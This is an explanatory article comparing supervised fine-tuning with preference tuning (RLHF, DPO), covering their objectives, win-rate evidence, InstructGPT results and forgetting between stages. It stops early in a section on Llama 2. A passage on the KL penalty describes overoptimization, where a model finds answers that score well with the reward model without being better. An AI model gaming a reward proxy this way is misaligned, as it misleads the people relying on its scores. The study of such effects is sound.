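# Is preference tuning worth its cost after supervised fine-tuning? The evidence on gains, harms and costs

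## The two training stages and what counts as a gain

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. In pretraining, its developers adjust its weights on a vast body of mostly web text until the tokens that actually come next get high probability. The result is a base model, which continues documents well but answers questions unreliably. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and Italy.

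Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two further stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, trains it to imitate good answers. Preference tuning then trains it on judgements of which of two answers is better. SFT is simple and fairly cheap. Preference tuning is more complicated and expensive, and after ChatGPT came out many companies doubted that they needed it. Lambert recalls a slogan from that time, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and thinks the evidence against it is obvious. He has built several of the best-known open preference-tuned models, so he has first-hand experience of the method and a stake in it. Whether he is right depends a good deal on which models are compared.

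### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT the developers collect prompts, get a person or a stronger model to write a good answer to each, and train the model to reproduce those answers. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

*x* is a prompt, *y* the example answer, *D* the dataset, and π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model would write exactly that answer, token by token. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, which is near zero when the model would almost certainly have written it and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Pretraining uses the same loss, but here the developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

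The SFT loss formula includes only one answer per prompt. If the model moves probability away from that answer, the loss rises by the same amount whether the probability goes to a harmless paraphrase or an invented fact. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, SFT can teach coherence, accuracy and safety if the examples show enough of them, but it doesn't optimize for them directly.

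OpenAI saw an early sign of the gap when it built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts, and the loss on held-out examples was getting worse after one pass through the data. They still trained for sixteen passes in total, because the extra training improved people's ratings of the answers.

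### Preference tuning

Preference tuning starts from the SFT checkpoint, which is the model at the end of SFT, and a collection of comparisons. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of the answers came from the team's own supervised models. Data sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy data. The labels are noisy; Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

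In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers next fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). They usually make it from the SFT checkpoint by swapping its last layer for one with a single output. The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

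If two answers have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to pick either. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training minimizes −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)) over the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

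Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model draws a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

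where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the tuned model generates, of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>); it is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part. The number β sets how much a given drift costs.

The KL penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and it learned from answers much like those of the SFT checkpoint. Its scores are unreliable for answers that are very different. Without some constraint, the optimizer finds answers that score well but read badly. This is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

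DPO, direct preference optimization, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal tuned model's probability for each answer is the SFT checkpoint's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The formula also implies that an answer with almost no probability under the SFT checkpoint stays rare unless its reward is enormous, which is one reason the quality of SFT matters so much to preference tuning.

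Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, written here for a single pair (training averages it over all of them):

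$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Δ(*y*) measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the answer *y* has become since the checkpoint. As before, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen SFT checkpoint, *y<sub>w</sub>* and *y<sub>l</sub>* are the chosen and rejected answers, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the model is tied to the checkpoint. At the first step the two models are identical, so Δ is zero for both answers and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*) increases relative to Δ(*y<sub>l</sub>*). Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most weight in each update.

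The methods ask for rather different things from whoever runs them:

| | SFT | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts, each with one good answer | Prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer | Preference pairs for the reward model, plus prompts without answers for the reinforcement learning |
| Models in play | The model itself | The model and a frozen SFT checkpoint, or its stored probabilities | The model, a frozen SFT checkpoint, a reward model and a value model that predicts the reward to come |
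| Fresh answers during training | None | None | At every step |
| Settings that SFT lacks | – | β | β, and the settings of the reward model and the PPO loop |

DPO is much closer to SFT in day-to-day work than RLHF is, because it mostly just adds paired data. RLHF requires training a separate reward model and running a system that generates text inside the training loop.

### Win rates, and the 85% figure

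Most evidence on preference tuning comes as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If there are no ties, 50% means the judge prefers each model equally often. Changing the judge or the opposing model changes the win rate, sometimes by a lot.

Take the judge first. In a summarization test, Rafailov and colleagues set an SFT model against one tuned with PPO. People preferred the SFT summary 43% of the time. GPT-4, standing in for a person as an AI judge, preferred it 27% of the time under a simple instruction and 32% when the instruction also asked which summary was more concise. If the rest count as wins for PPO, then the gain from preference tuning over SFT is a modest 57% or an impressive 73%, for the same two models. (The human figure rests on only 122 respondents.)

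A win rate also depends on the opponent. The best-known result is that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters, 85 ± 3% of the time. That GPT-3 was the base model, which had been through neither stage, so the 85% reflects SFT and RLHF together, not what RLHF adds to SFT. Prompting alone can achieve some of the same gain. When Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples before GPT-3's instructions, with no further training, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%. The relevant comparison here is with their own 175-billion-parameter SFT model, against which InstructGPT won about 73% of the time.

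At 85%, the judges pick the tuned model nearly six times for each time they pick the other; at 73%, they pick it a bit under three times. The 73% result is still a large gain, but one can't calculate it by subtracting win rates against different opponents. For example, the InstructGPT team ranks its SFT model above GPT-3 with worked examples, yet InstructGPT's margin over the SFT model is nominally larger than its margin over GPT-3 with worked examples. The error bars overlap, so the difference between the two margins is probably not meaningful.

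The same mistake is easy to make with other InstructGPT results. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) credits human feedback for labelers preferring a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is fair only if "human feedback" includes the answers that people wrote for SFT, not just the rankings. The often-cited fall in made-up information, from 41% to 21% of answers on tasks such as summarization, is likewise a comparison with the base model.

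### What to compare with

The obvious baseline for a preference-tuned model is the SFT checkpoint it started from. Comparing the two shows whether preference tuning improved the model, which is what someone deciding whether to continue past SFT wants to know, but it doesn't show why. InstructGPT's RLHF stage used rankings for 33,000 prompts and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, while SFT used 13,000 prompts with written answers. More data and training might have helped in any form. The SFT checkpoint also depended partly on preference data, because Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's score to choose which supervised model to keep. If anything, this made their baseline stronger than plain SFT would have been.

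One way to test whether the gains come from the comparisons is to train the SFT checkpoint further on only the chosen answer from each pair, using the ordinary SFT loss. This continued SFT uses the same prompts and good answers as preference tuning but leaves out the contrast with rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts, under the name Preferred-FT. It brought no significant improvement over the SFT model, while DPO beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, with GPT-4 as judge. The gain in that experiment therefore came from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

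The summarization result is limited evidence, because the chosen summaries came from a model much like the SFT checkpoint and so left little to imitate. Many newer preference datasets are quite different. Lambert describes two, for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. A small model might learn a good deal just from copying the chosen answers, and without a continued-SFT baseline researchers can't separate that gain from the gain due to preference tuning. Sometimes the starting SFT model and the model fine-tuned on the chosen answers are the same. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

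To decide how to spend its money, a team needs a third comparison, against a model that got the same budget in new supervised data, with more prompts, more answers, and perhaps better ones. A preference stage could easily beat the SFT checkpoint, beat continued SFT as well, and still be a poor use of the money because the same sum spent on new demonstrations would have improved the model more. The preference stage could also be the better use of the money, since picking the better of two answers usually takes less effort than writing a good one.

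"The same budget" needs a unit, and the choice of unit affects the comparison. In their main experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues split a fixed number of training examples between the two stages. This treats an example answer and a preference label as equally expensive, although in their own synthetic math data an answer cost $0.0023 and a label $0.0011. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fix the budget in dollars instead, and note that earlier comparisons of human and synthetic preference data typically fixed the number of samples. Dollars are the better unit for a decision, but a budget for annotation alone leaves out compute and engineers' time. For RLHF, which needs extra models and constant generation, this omission makes the second stage look like better value than it is.

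### Where verifiable rewards come in

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can now also follow SFT. In RLVR, a program checks the answer, for example by running a test suite on code or matching a known solution to a math problem. No one judges which answer is better, so a gain from RLVR is not evidence about the value of preference data. RLVR is still relevant here because it is an alternative to preference tuning for skills that both could improve. The two methods can also complement each other, since no program can check some qualities, such as whether a reply to a worried user strikes the right tone.

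Actual pipelines combine these methods. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. Training for DeepSeek's R1 ends with a round of reinforcement learning that combines verifiable rewards with preference reward models. According to Lambert, leading commercial models now go through many rounds of training, and their makers don't publish the details. A score for the finished model therefore can't show what preference tuning contributed. Measuring that requires checkpoints from just before and just after the stage, or a separate training run that leaves it out.

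## Theory: what comparisons can teach that demonstrations cannot

A team with an SFT checkpoint can pay people to write more answers or to compare existing ones. People who favor comparisons usually argue that judging answers is easier than writing them, that SFT data contains no bad answers to learn from, and that SFT trains a model to imitate everything in its data while RLHF trains it toward answers that score well. Each argument is partly right, and a toy example with three possible answers helps show to what extent.

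### What imitation converges to

Suppose people answering a prompt write answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies, so a perfectly trained SFT model gives the worst answer, C, 20% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10. With more demonstrations from the same writers, the model could estimate the three frequencies more precisely, but the expected reward would stay at 0.10.

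Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward only when it generates the example answer exactly, and the reward is 1/π(*y*|*x*), the inverse of the model's probability of writing that answer. An answer the model would write 20% of the time has an implicit reward of 5, and one it would write 0.1% of the time has a reward of 1,000. The larger reward exactly offsets the answer's rarity, so SFT gives a careless answer in the dataset as much weight as a careful one.

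A variant of SFT described by Jiang and colleagues can soften this without any preference data. It multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token, so unlikely text has less influence on training. But some text is unlikely because it is better than what the model usually writes, and the variant reduces its influence too.

### What RLHF converges to

The derivation of DPO above started from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. The solution takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint:

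$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since *r*(*y*) = β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Let *Z* be its sum and let π\*(*y*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*. Then

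$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is π\*. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of this result that also covers a model too limited to represent π\* exactly. The optimum is then the representable model with the smallest KL divergence from itself to π\*.

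Here is the toy example with β = 1, and with the much weaker penalty β = 0.1 for comparison:

| Answer | SFT probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.59 | above 0.999 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

With β = 1, the expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.53 and the KL divergence is about 0.21, so the objective rises from 0.10 to about 0.33. Always answering B would earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence of 1.20 would reduce the objective to −0.20, below the unchanged checkpoint's 0.10. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the same drift is a tenth as large, and the model answers B almost every time. Developers therefore choose how far RLHF concentrates probability when they set β.

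Another answer, D, is brilliant and has a reward of 5. If the SFT checkpoint gives D a probability of zero, the tuned model does too, because zero times exp(5) is zero. If the checkpoint gives D a probability of one in a million, the tuned model gives it about one in ten thousand. Even that is optimistic, because RLHF learns from sampled answers and would rarely sample D. A single demonstration of D, however, adds it directly to the SFT loss. Demonstrations can therefore introduce behavior that the model lacks, while RLHF mostly changes how often the model does things it can already do.

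### Whether judging is easier than writing

In RLHF, the rewards come from people's judgments. Suppose a judge looks at two random answers from the same 50/30/20 mixture and always picks the better one. The judge picks B 51% of the time and C only 4%, for an average reward of 0.47, and doesn't need to be able to write B. A noisier judge, who follows the Bradley-Terry formula and so picks B over A only 73% of the time, still averages 0.31. In this sense, labels can exceed the skill of the people who wrote the demonstrations.

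Learning from comparisons only works if judges can recognize the better answer. Suppose C is a fluent, confident mistake, and judges give it the reward B deserves and B the reward C deserves. RLHF at β = 1 then raises the probability of C from 20% to 47%. A reader can check most of what matters in a short summary of a Reddit post, but judging a long proof or a medical opinion well may take nearly as much expertise as writing one.

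The value lies in the judgments, and RLHF is only one way to use them. If a team weights each sampled answer by exp(*r*/β) and then runs ordinary SFT, the optimum is the same π\* as before. If it keeps only B, SFT yields a model that always answers B. Jiang and colleagues list a published method that reweights SFT by reward in much the same way as the first example. The ease of judging answers is therefore a reason to collect judgments, but it doesn't determine whether to use them in RLHF, DPO or a filtered round of SFT.

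The toy example fits the Preferred-FT result badly. In the example, imitating a noisy judge's picks raises the reward from 0.10 to 0.31, but Rafailov and colleagues found no significant gain from Preferred-FT, perhaps because their chosen summaries left little to imitate.

### What bad answers add

Preference data labels bad answers as bad, whereas an SFT dataset may contain them without labeling them. That label is useful on its own. If the model in the toy example stops giving answer C and C's probability is divided between the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, B's probability rises to 0.375 and so does the expected reward. Jiang and colleagues describe work on reasoning tasks in which researchers trained models only by penalizing wrong answers and often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

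SFT trains the model to predict each token after a correct beginning taken from the example. In use, the model continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in training, where further mistakes are more likely. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* notes that SFT never evaluates the model on its own generations. RLHF does, because it scores whole answers the model wrote.

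Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much. In robotics, practice helps because a robot that drifts off course can learn to steer back. A language model can only append tokens, so it can't undo a mistake unless someone gives it a way to. Their objection is weaker for models that write out long reasoning, which can correct an error a few sentences later.

A team does not necessarily need preference labels to get a contrast, either. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* fits a reward model to demonstrations alone while training the language model. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behavior. The method improved on plain SFT and better separated preferred from non-preferred continuations.

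Treating the model's own answers as bad is not enough to improve on SFT. SPIN pairs each demonstration, as the chosen answer, with a sample from the model, as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to SFT's. The loss term for rejected answers pushes down each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, and because the probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel out on average. To get more than SFT, a method needs a loss that treats samples unequally or a way to tell good samples from bad ones.

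### Why online training should add nothing on paper

DPO is an offline method because it never generates new answers during training, while RLHF is online. Swamy and colleagues ask what RLHF could gain from training a reward model and generating new answers. No person looks at the new answers, and everything the reward model encodes about human preferences came from the original pairs. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any.

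They turn this into a theorem using the DPO trick of treating the language model's own probabilities as a reward. They assume that the separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the language model, that the language model can represent the ideal solution, and that training finds the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, fitting the reward model and running DPO are the same maximization over the same functions, so both arrive at the same *r*. Reinforcement learning on *r* then produces the same model as DPO.

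In practice online training does better. The team summarized Reddit posts with Pythia, a family of small open models, and kept the SFT checkpoint, preference pairs, loss and settings the same for both methods. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom ones. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones:

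| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26% | 31% |
| Offline DPO | 50% | 55% |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56% | 61% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59% | 59% |

Most of the gain over SFT came from the offline pairs, which accounted for about 24 of the 33 points for the smaller model. This matters more than the online gap to a team deciding whether to go beyond SFT, because the offline step is much cheaper. But the experiment has no continued-SFT baseline, so on its own it can't show how much of those 24 points came from the contrast within the pairs.

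### The gap between generating and verifying

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the online advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making optimization easier. Online training on top of DPO still helped when all the pairs came from the SFT checkpoint, so more varied data for the reward model doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. The researchers did find that a separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a language model used as a reward model, even with the same starting point and data.

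Their explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing it. In their maze example, judging a path requires knowing only whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of preferences may be enough to train a model to judge answers well but too small to train one directly to write them well. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the models that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible models.

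The theorem doesn't rule this out, because being able to represent the same functions doesn't make them equally easy to learn. With unlimited preference data, the advantage should disappear. In their experiments, the advantage stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data. They take this to mean that summarization needs far more preference pairs than they had.

The summarization task seems to have such a gap. When the team used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote them did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

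The explanation also predicts that online training should not help on tasks where checking an answer is as hard as generating one. The team tested two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human-written text, and anyone who knows it could simply write it out. The online round left the score essentially unchanged, from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly to 0.358.

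Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. A reward model that can't predict the hidden reference text will give poor scores, and online training on poor scores would fail under almost any theory. In the two-word task, preference tuning still helped even though online training added nothing, because offline DPO more than tripled SFT's 6.3% win rate. Some of that gain may be imitation of GPT-4o, which wrote both answers in each pair and also acted as the judge.

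### Why the second stage can undo the first

In a real network, preference tuning changes the same weights as SFT and no longer includes the SFT loss, so our assumption so far that it simply adds to SFT may not hold. The KL penalty holds the model near the SFT checkpoint only on the prompts used for preference tuning. If the SFT data covered other kinds of prompts, the model can drift on those without any penalty.

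Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, measure the damage with an optimality gap. They combine the two losses as

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where λ sets how much the DPO loss counts. The gap is the difference between *f*<sub>λ</sub> for the trained model and the lowest value that any setting of the weights could reach. They prove that for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves a gap that doesn't shrink to zero, however long each stage runs.

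The proof uses a model with a single weight θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. The DPO loss always pushes θ down and the SFT loss always pushes it up. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss is lowest at θ = −5. But the loss trained last has more influence on the final θ, so after DPO and then an equally long run of SFT, θ ends up at zero or above, where the combined loss is at least about 0.25 above its minimum.

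The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, and shows only that bad cases exist. The evidence for the usual order is experimental. With Pythia-1B, SFT followed by DPO gave a better DPO loss than joint training but generally a worse SFT loss, as one would expect if DPO partly undid the effects of SFT.

Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to train on both losses at once. At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. They prove that its gap shrinks toward zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is from its own best value, weighted by λ, and takes a step on the loss with the larger weighted distance. Both methods take about as long as sequential training, while computing the two losses together at every step took up to 58% longer.

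On Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, sequential training won 57–66% of comparisons with the preference dataset's own answers, while the two alternating methods won 84–88%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, differed by only a few points and overlapped. However, GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers, and GPT-4-Turbo, a related model, may favor their style when it judges. The comparison is good evidence for interleaving the stages, but because it lacks an SFT-only model, it provides little evidence about whether a team should have stopped after SFT.

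### Predictions that experiments can check

If these arguments are right, several things should show up in experiments:

- Preference tuning should beat continued SFT on the same chosen answers, provided that judges can reliably tell the two answers apart. The delta learning hypothesis goes further and predicts a gain even when both answers are weaker than the model's own.
- When the checkpoint rarely produces a good answer, demonstrations should be the better purchase. Comparisons should become more valuable as the checkpoint improves. A team can get a rough idea beforehand by sampling a couple of dozen answers per prompt and asking judges whether the best is much better than the typical one.
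- RLHF should have little advantage over DPO on short answers, or where judging requires already knowing the answer. Swamy and colleagues expect its advantage to grow on long tasks that need planning, such as conversations over many turns.
- Skills learned in SFT should decline most when the preference data covers different prompts or rewards a different style, and mixing SFT steps into the second stage should reduce the loss.

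## Blind human comparisons of supervised and preference-tuned models

In a blind comparison, people read two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one. This method captures what users care about better than any exam score, but it is slow and noisy, and the result depends on the judges. The early case for preference tuning rested on a few such studies from 2020 to 2023, which reported large gains. A 2026 study from Qatar found that expert-made preference data added little to expert-made supervised fine-tuning data. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies added different things to different models.

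### Summaries of Reddit posts

InstructGPT's method comes largely from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The team applied SFT, reward modeling and PPO to Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and could repeat the cycle with summaries from the improved model. People chose between two summaries at a time, drawn from the current model, the original supervised model, other baselines and the human-written references.

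If a model imitated human-written reference summaries perfectly, its summaries would be equally good on average, and judges would prefer them half the time. To be preferred well over half the time, a model has to write better summaries than the people it learned from. In the experiments described earlier, judges preferred the summaries from Swamy and colleagues' SFT models to the references well under half the time, and those from Rafailov and colleagues' PPO and DPO models more than half the time. These judges were AI models, however, and people saw a smaller gap between SFT and PPO than GPT-4 did.

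Ouyang and colleagues report that the researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other on only 73 ± 4% of comparisons, even though summaries are easy to check. Success on summaries is also weak evidence of success on advice, stories or code, where answers are longer and harder to check.

### InstructGPT against a supervised model

For InstructGPT, OpenAI moved from one task to whatever customers typed into its test interface. About 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who ranked the answers and rated each from 1 to 7. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data. The team compared the other models with its 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which performed near the middle of the group.

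Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers liked the RLHF models most, followed by the SFT models, GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 without them. The paper charts win rates for all three sizes but gives an exact figure only for the largest, where labelers preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model 73.4 ± 2% of the time.

Labelers also compared the same SFT model, which had learned from 13,000 prompts with labelers' answers, with two other supervised models. These were versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, which are large collections of standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, phrased as instructions. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 version won 26.8%. Choosing the right kind of supervised data therefore moved labelers'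 preferences about as far as adding RLHF did. Unless better supervised data has been tried first, a gain credited to preference tuning might have been achievable without it.

Given these margins, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a model that beats the SFT model 73% of the time would beat the T0 version about 88% of the time. But labelers who compared InstructGPT and the T0 version directly preferred InstructGPT 79 ± 4% of the time.

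The SFT model also had handicaps unrelated to learning by imitation. Labelers invented 89% of its training prompts, while customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts, all the PPO prompts, and the test prompts. The team produced many of the SFT prompts by combining one instruction with different sets of worked examples, so they were less varied than their number suggests. The training answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens, roughly one sentence, for labeler-written prompts and 39 for customer prompts. A model that imitates one-sentence answers to invented tasks will probably do poorly when a customer asks for a story. In a separate test of sentence continuation, labelers ranked the SFT model below GPT-3, and the team suspected that its continuations were very short or degenerate.

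Other choices made the test harder for RLHF. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with an SFT model trained for sixteen passes, but started RLHF from a different checkpoint, trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. It also told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so they judged InstructGPT by a different standard from the one used to train it.

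The gain also depended on the KL penalty coefficient, β. Labelers' ratings peaked at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and were poor when the team removed the penalty or set β to 2.

### Labelers who produced no training data

The people who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so RLHF might have just fitted the model to their tastes. To check, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors. These held-out labelers had produced none of the training data and, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

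The reward models passed a similar check. Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the training labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy.

Both results suggest that the model did not just fit the preferences of 40 people. They are weaker evidence about users in general, because the new labelers came from the same labor market and followed instructions from the same researchers. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they often didn't know why a customer wanted the answer.

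### Truthfulness and made-up facts

People can prefer a less accurate answer, and the preference-tuned models were not always more accurate than the SFT model. TruthfulQA has 817 short questions, many of which are easy to answer with a common misconception. The table shows the share of answers that were both true and informative, as graded by classifiers trained for this purpose. "PPO" is plain RLHF, and "InstructGPT" is the version that was also trained on some pretraining text during RLHF.

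| Parameters | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

The RLHF models improved a great deal with size, while the SFT models didn't improve. Much of the difference at the largest size comes from how often the models gave informative answers. The SFT model's answers were true 51.5% of the time, but only about half of those true answers were informative, compared with nearly all of the PPO model's. The lead also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest InstructGPT model fell to 31.5%, against 20.6% for SFT.

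However, labelers found that the preference-tuned models made up information more than twice as often as the supervised ones on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the text supplied. The data behind the charts in OpenAI's announcement pool all model sizes and give rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for SFT. The paper's figure for InstructGPT, mentioned earlier, is 21%.

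Length could explain some of this, since a single invented detail is enough to mark an answer down and a one-sentence answer has few chances to contain one. But a team building a summarization tool should still take the figure seriously, because labelers can prefer the fuller answer overall and miss, or forgive, an unsupported detail.

Preference tuning made little difference to whether labelers judged an answer appropriate for a customer assistant. They approved 81.1% of GPT-3's answers, 88.0% of the SFT models' and 90.2% of InstructGPT's, so SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement.

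### Successive rounds in Llama 2

Meta put its open chat models through five rounds of RLHF after SFT, labelled V1 to V5 in *Llama 2* (2023). Human comparisons of all five versions could have shown whether preference tuning kept improving the models after the first round, but people judged only the major versions. To save money and time, the team used its latest reward model's scores to choose among the candidates in each round.

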